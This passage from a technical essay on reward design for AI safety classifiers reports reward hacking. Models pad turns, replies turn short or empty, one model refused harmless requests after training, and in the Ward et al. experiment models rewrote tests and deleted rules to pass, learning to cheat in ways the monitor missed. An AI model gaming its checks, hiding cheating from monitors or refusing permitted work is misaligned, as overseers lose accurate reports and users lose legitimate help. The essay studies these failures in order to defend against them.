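Gao and colleagues tried two remedies. One capped the step rewards so that good steps couldn't add up to a large positive total. The other used the difference between neighbouring steps' scores as the reward. These differences telescope, as in potential-based shaping, so extra steps no longer increase the total.

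Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, proposed PURE, which scores a solution by its worst step, so repeating a good step can't raise the score. However, a nearly empty response contains few errors for the reward model to detect, and some of their models learned to produce such responses. Checking the final answer on about a tenth of the problems reduced the gaming further.

A classifier that labels stored conversations can't add turns to collect more reward, because the user has already written all the messages. But a classifier could do this if its actions can lengthen the conversation. Suppose it earns 1 point for every benign turn it allows and can ask users to clarify their requests. By asking ten unnecessary questions, it could get ten harmless answers and earn 10 extra points. Murphy and Saenz's clinical agents similarly asked too many questions when the credit for asking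 exceeded the penalty.

Padding can also happen within a turn. Rewarding a classifier for each warning sign it names encourages long lists. Deducting points for invented signs, as *TRACE* does, removes only part of the incentive, because the classifier can still list signs that are real but irrelevant to its decision.

Scoring a conversation by its worst turn would give Path B no credit for its correct refusal, because with a fixed miss penalty of 2, the lowest reward is −2 on both Path A and Path B. After the first miss, further misses would not lower the score. The minimum is better suited to proofs, where one wrong step can invalidate the conclusion, than to conversations, where each further refusal may prevent more harm.

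### When a classifier's score trains another model

A model trained with a safety classifier's score as its reward can also learn to exploit the classifier. TARS, the method in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, trains a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to reason before it answers. For harmful prompts, a moderation classifier rates the answer from 0 to 1 in several categories of harm. The reward is 1 if the highest rating is below 0.1, and 1 minus that rating otherwise. Because the classifier measures only harm, a thoughtful refusal, an unrelated remark and a blank response can all earn full reward even if it rates every answer correctly. In early runs on harmful prompts alone, the reward quickly reached its maximum, responses became much shorter, and the model began refusing harmless requests. The researchers fixed this by adding ordinary requests and harmless requests that sound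 dangerous, and by using a separate model to reward helpful answers to both.

### Comparing a classifier with trivial policies

Before training, a designer can calculate how much a proposed reward would give a classifier that allows everything and one that refuses everything. If the training set consisted of attacks like the example conversation, a classifier that refused everything would earn half of the maximum reward.

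Adding one benign four-turn conversation for every attack makes both trivial policies unattractive without changing the reward table. Allowing everything then averages −2 per conversation and refusing everything averages −1, while correct decisions still average 4.

Test scores need the same comparison. The table applies it to Chakravyuh's Analyzer, using the 145 scams and 30 benign scenarios that its percentages imply. The last column assumes that 1% of messages in live use are scams.

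| Detector | Scams caught (%) | Benign flagged (%) | F1 | Alarms correct in live use (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags everything | 100 | 100 | 0.91 | 1 |
| First version | 100 | 36 | 0.96 | 3 |
| Second version | 99.3 | 6.7 | 0.99 | 13 |

Flagging every example gets an F1 of 0.91 because most of the test set is scams. The first trained version scored 0.96, only 0.05 above that baseline. The two trained versions differ by only 0.03 in F1, although the first raised more than five times as many false alarms.

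Developers should therefore report misses and false alarms separately, along with the number of benign examples, since a low false-alarm rate measured on only 30 benign examples means little. If only 1% of messages were scams, about seven of every eight alarms would be false even with the second version.

### Conversation length as a false cue

A classifier can also earn a high score from a feature that accompanies harm in its training data but has no real connection to it. Conversation length is one such feature that is easy to overlook. In *PsychoPass*, Ozmen and Majumdar (2026) generated 7,525 multi-turn attacks in which one model kept revising its requests until another model complied or the attack reached its limit of eight turns. They converted each message into a vector and used the path from one vector to the next to predict whether the attack would succeed.

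Simple classifiers reached an AUROC of 0.991, but almost all of that performance came from attack length. Failed attacks used all eight turns, while successful ones ended after 3.3 on average. Removing the turn count from the inputs made almost no difference, because the total path length carried nearly the same information.

Ozmen and Majumdar then used only the first six turns of conversations that had at least six, and the AUROC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70. Successful attacks made up 69.6% of the original set but only 21.9% of the shortened one, because nearly all the failed attacks remained but only about 12% of the successful ones did. Successes that take many turns may be harder to recognise than quick ones, so length may not explain the whole drop. Even so, an AUROC of 0.991 was clearly a poor measure of how well the classifiers recognised successful attacks from their content.

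Both classes in this study are attacks, so the result doesn't measure how well length separates attacks from benign conversations. The same problem can arise with benign conversations whenever they end for different reasons than attacks do. Suppose every benign conversation in a training set has three turns and every attack has five, with the harmful request last. A classifier could make no errors on this set, without reading the text, by allowing the first four turns and refusing the fifth. In live use, it would refuse the fifth message of every benign conversation that got that long.

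Matching the lengths of benign and harmful conversations removes the most obvious form of this cue. Ma and colleagues did this for ShallowDefend by choosing benign conversations with the same depth as the attacks and a similar surface form. A turn-by-turn classifier also needs training examples in which the harmful request appears at different turns. If the request always came at the fifth turn, the classifier could catch every attack by refusing the fifth turn of every conversation, without using the text.

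Ozmen and Majumdar recommend reporting results both with and without length matching. A large gap between the two suggests that the classifier relies on length. Keeping the unmatched result is reasonable because length may be somewhat informative in live traffic, though only if live conversations end for the same reasons as those in the test set.

### Measures outside the reward

The training reward can't reveal a flaw in the reward itself. Under SecureAI-Guard's linear confidence reward, for example, a model could raise its training score by overstating its certainty without making better decisions. Evaluation therefore needs a measure that leaves out shaping terms (bonuses and penalties that the designer added to guide learning). For the example conversation, that measure could count misses and false blocks against human labels.

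When a model supplies the reward, a different model should do the evaluation. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, the reward is based on a rubric, or list of criteria. One model checks the criteria during training, and three judges from different model families evaluate the results.

The framework separates two sources of failure. The training judge may mark a criterion as met when stronger judges mark it as unmet. Or the judges may apply the rubric correctly but favour an answer that judges without the rubric rate as worse.

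If the judge overlooks a contradiction between a safety classifier's verdict and its explanation, the developer needs a better judge. If the explanation meets every criterion but gives a human reviewer no useful reason for the verdict, the developer needs to change the criteria, since more accurate judging would only reinforce the problem.

Using a panel of models as judges reduces dependence on any one of them, but models from different companies can make the same mistakes. People should still check a sample of decisions, including some that earned high rewards, because a review of only low-scoring outputs will find ordinary errors but miss the gaming.

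### Removing reward terms one at a time

When a reward has several parts, retraining with one part removed at a time can show which part caused a problem. For Chakravyuh's eight-part reward, this would take nine training runs, including one with the full reward, or 27 with three random seeds for each version. This is a lot of work for a hackathon project but may be manageable for a small guard model.

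Rescoring existing outputs takes much less compute than retraining. Chakravyuh's page does this by applying two reward profiles to the same output. The comparison shows which outputs score higher under each reward, but a model trained on the new reward may produce outputs that neither earlier model did. Rescoring is therefore much more useful for rejecting a bad reward than for approving a good one.

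Designers using GRPO should also measure how much each reward term varies within a group, because normalisation can make a small term dominate, as it did for Wang's household agents. Suppose a correct label adds 0.9 to the reward and a well-written explanation adds up to 0.1. If all eight outputs in a group give the correct label, the explanation score alone determines the advantages.

A reward term may be necessary even if it rarely changes the reward. Ma and colleagues' rule against empty replies has no effect while the model answers every message. Without the rule, a model that left a reply empty could still earn the reward, and training could make empty replies more common. An ablation may not show that the rule is needed if training ends before the model tries an empty reply, so designers should also write examples of the loophole by hand and check that they earn a low reward.

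### Penalising only the gaming a monitor detects

In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that deducting points from outputs a monitor flags as gaming can leave a model that games its reward in ways the monitor can't detect.

Ward and colleagues cite the documents that developers published with several recent frontier models as evidence that these models also game rewards, though they don't estimate how often it happens. Any estimate would depend on how many tasks contained a loophole and how much of the gaming the developer could detect.

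The main experiment trained Qwen3-8B on arithmetic puzzles. The model had to combine a list of numbers to reach a target, using each number once, and return its answer as code together with a test. It earned the reward if its answer passed its own test, so it could cheat by replacing the test with one that always passed, deleting the rule about using each number once, or substituting an easier puzzle.

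The monitor detected every always-passing test and no other kind of cheating. Before reinforcement learning, the model cheated on 4.7% of puzzles, including 2.0% where it used an always-passing test and 1.6% where it deleted the rule. After training without the monitor, it used always-passing tests on most puzzles. When training penalized flagged answers, it stopped using these tests but deleted the rule on about 26% of puzzles, so a developer who relied on the monitor would have measured a cheating rate of 0. The size of the penalty made little difference.

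Ward and colleagues also trained a much smaller model in six toy environments. In one, the model earned 1 point for answering a simple question. On questions about colour, it also earned an unintended 0.1 points for each use of "indeed", "actually", "exactly" or "quite". The monitor detected all of these words except "indeed". When training penalised flagged answers, the model learned to use "indeed" consistently.

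The policy gradient suggests why a larger penalty doesn't help. If a model chooses among strategies through a softmax, the gradient for the score $z_k$ of strategy $k$ is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_k} = \pi_k\,(R_k - J)$$

where $\pi_k$ is the probability of the strategy, $R_k$ is its expected reward and $J$ is the average reward over all strategies. Suppose honest attempts succeed half of the time and both kinds of cheating always earn 1. If the detectable kind takes over, $J$ approaches 1 and the other kind has almost no advantage left. If a penalty eliminates the detectable kind, $J$ stays near 0.5, so undetected cheating keeps an advantage of about 0.5. Doubling the penalty changes nothing once the flagged behaviour has disappeared.

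Ward and colleagues' alternative, GRAFT, uses the monitor without changing the reward, so the model gains nothing by avoiding detection. It adds two sets of new neurons to the model and leaves the original weights fixed. Answers that the monitor doesn't flag update both sets, while flagged answers update only the second. After training, the developer deletes the second set, which removes much of what the model learned from cheating.

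With both sets, the trained model used tests that always pass on up to 38% of puzzles. Deleting the second set reduced all forms of cheating to nearly zero. In a version of the task where these kinds of cheating were impossible, the model also solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than before training. When Ward and colleagues updated both sets on every answer and still deleted the second, the model cheated on about 22% of puzzles, so nearly eliminating cheating required controlling which sets each answer updated.

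GRAFT requires extra training on similar tasks that lack the loophole, and the researchers used ordinary programming problems for this. For a safety classifier, the equivalent might be a smaller set of conversations with carefully checked human labels. The researchers did not train a safety classifier, and their penalty result comes from only three random seeds. Their monitor's blind spot was also unusually simple, because it always caught one kind of cheating and never caught the others. Real monitors tend to catch some examples of most kinds, which could make a penalty more effective.

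The result is still a strong reason to exclude at least one check for gaming from the reward. If a developer penalises every contradiction that a judge finds in a classifier's explanations, the number of contradictions could fall because the explanations improved or because the classifier learned to write vague ones. A person or a second judge whose judgments never influenced training can better tell which happened.
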